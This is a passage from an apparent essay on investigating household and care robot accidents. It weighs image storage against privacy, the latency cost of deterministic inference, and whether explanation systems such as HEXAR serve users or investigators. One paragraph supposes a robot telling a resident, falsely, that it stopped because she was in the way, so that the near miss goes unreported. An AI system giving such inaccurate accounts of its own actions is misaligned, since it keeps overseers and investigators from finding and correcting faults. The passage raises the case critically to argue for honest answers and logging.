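Storing inputs saves memory but reduces privacy, since the inputs are pictures of people's homes. Blurring faces before storage would help the residents, but a replay would then start from a different input than the one the policy received. It is probably better to keep the original images encrypted on the robot and overwrite them after a day or so, unless there is an accident or the resident asks to save them. Residents may still refuse to have any images stored, but they should know that investigators may then be unable to replay an accident.

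Exact repeatability can also slow a robot's responses, especially if its policy runs on a server that handles many requests together. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an average slowdown of 34.35 per cent for language models, compared with 61.5 per cent for an earlier method. If a policy that normally responds in 200 milliseconds took a third longer, a robot moving at one metre per second would travel almost 7 centimetres further before reacting, and repeatability is not worth having if that extra distance causes collisions.

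A designer may therefore accept a close but inexact replay. This should usually be good enough when the policy strongly favoured one action, but it is much less useful when two actions were nearly tied, because a rounding difference may then have determined whether the robot stopped.

### Explanations for users and evidence for investigators

A person waiting for coffee needs to hear, preferably within a couple of seconds, that the robot is on its charger, so she can unplug it and ask again. An investigator would want to know how long it had been there, whether it gave any warning, which log entries support the explanation, and whether anything else was wrong.

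HEXAR's design suits users better than accident investigators. Because it consults one explainer, it avoids cluttering the answer with false statements, but it can also leave out a second fault. In Rose's flat, a similar system might have reported the lost connection and omitted the damaged sensors. That would have been a reasonable answer for a user, but anyone who relied on it would have missed one of the blocked routes to an alarm. About 13 of the 180 answers (7 per cent) contained false statements, which are a nuisance to a user but a serious matter in an accident report.

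Explanations can also make people trust a robot more than they should. Love and colleagues measured accuracy and left the effects on users for later studies, so their results don't show whether people could have recognised the false answers. Suppose a robot nearly hits a resident and then tells her it stopped because she was in the way. If she believes it, she may not report the near miss, and investigators may not hear of the fault until somebody is hurt. An answer such as "I stopped suddenly, and I don't know why" is less reassuring and more likely to get the robot inspected.

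One robot can serve both purposes if it generates answers and also keeps the original data. It should also log what it told people, when it told them, and which records each answer came from. If a robot tells a nurse that the corridor is clear and she steps into the path of a cart, the robot's statement belongs in the why-because graph, regardless of how it was produced.
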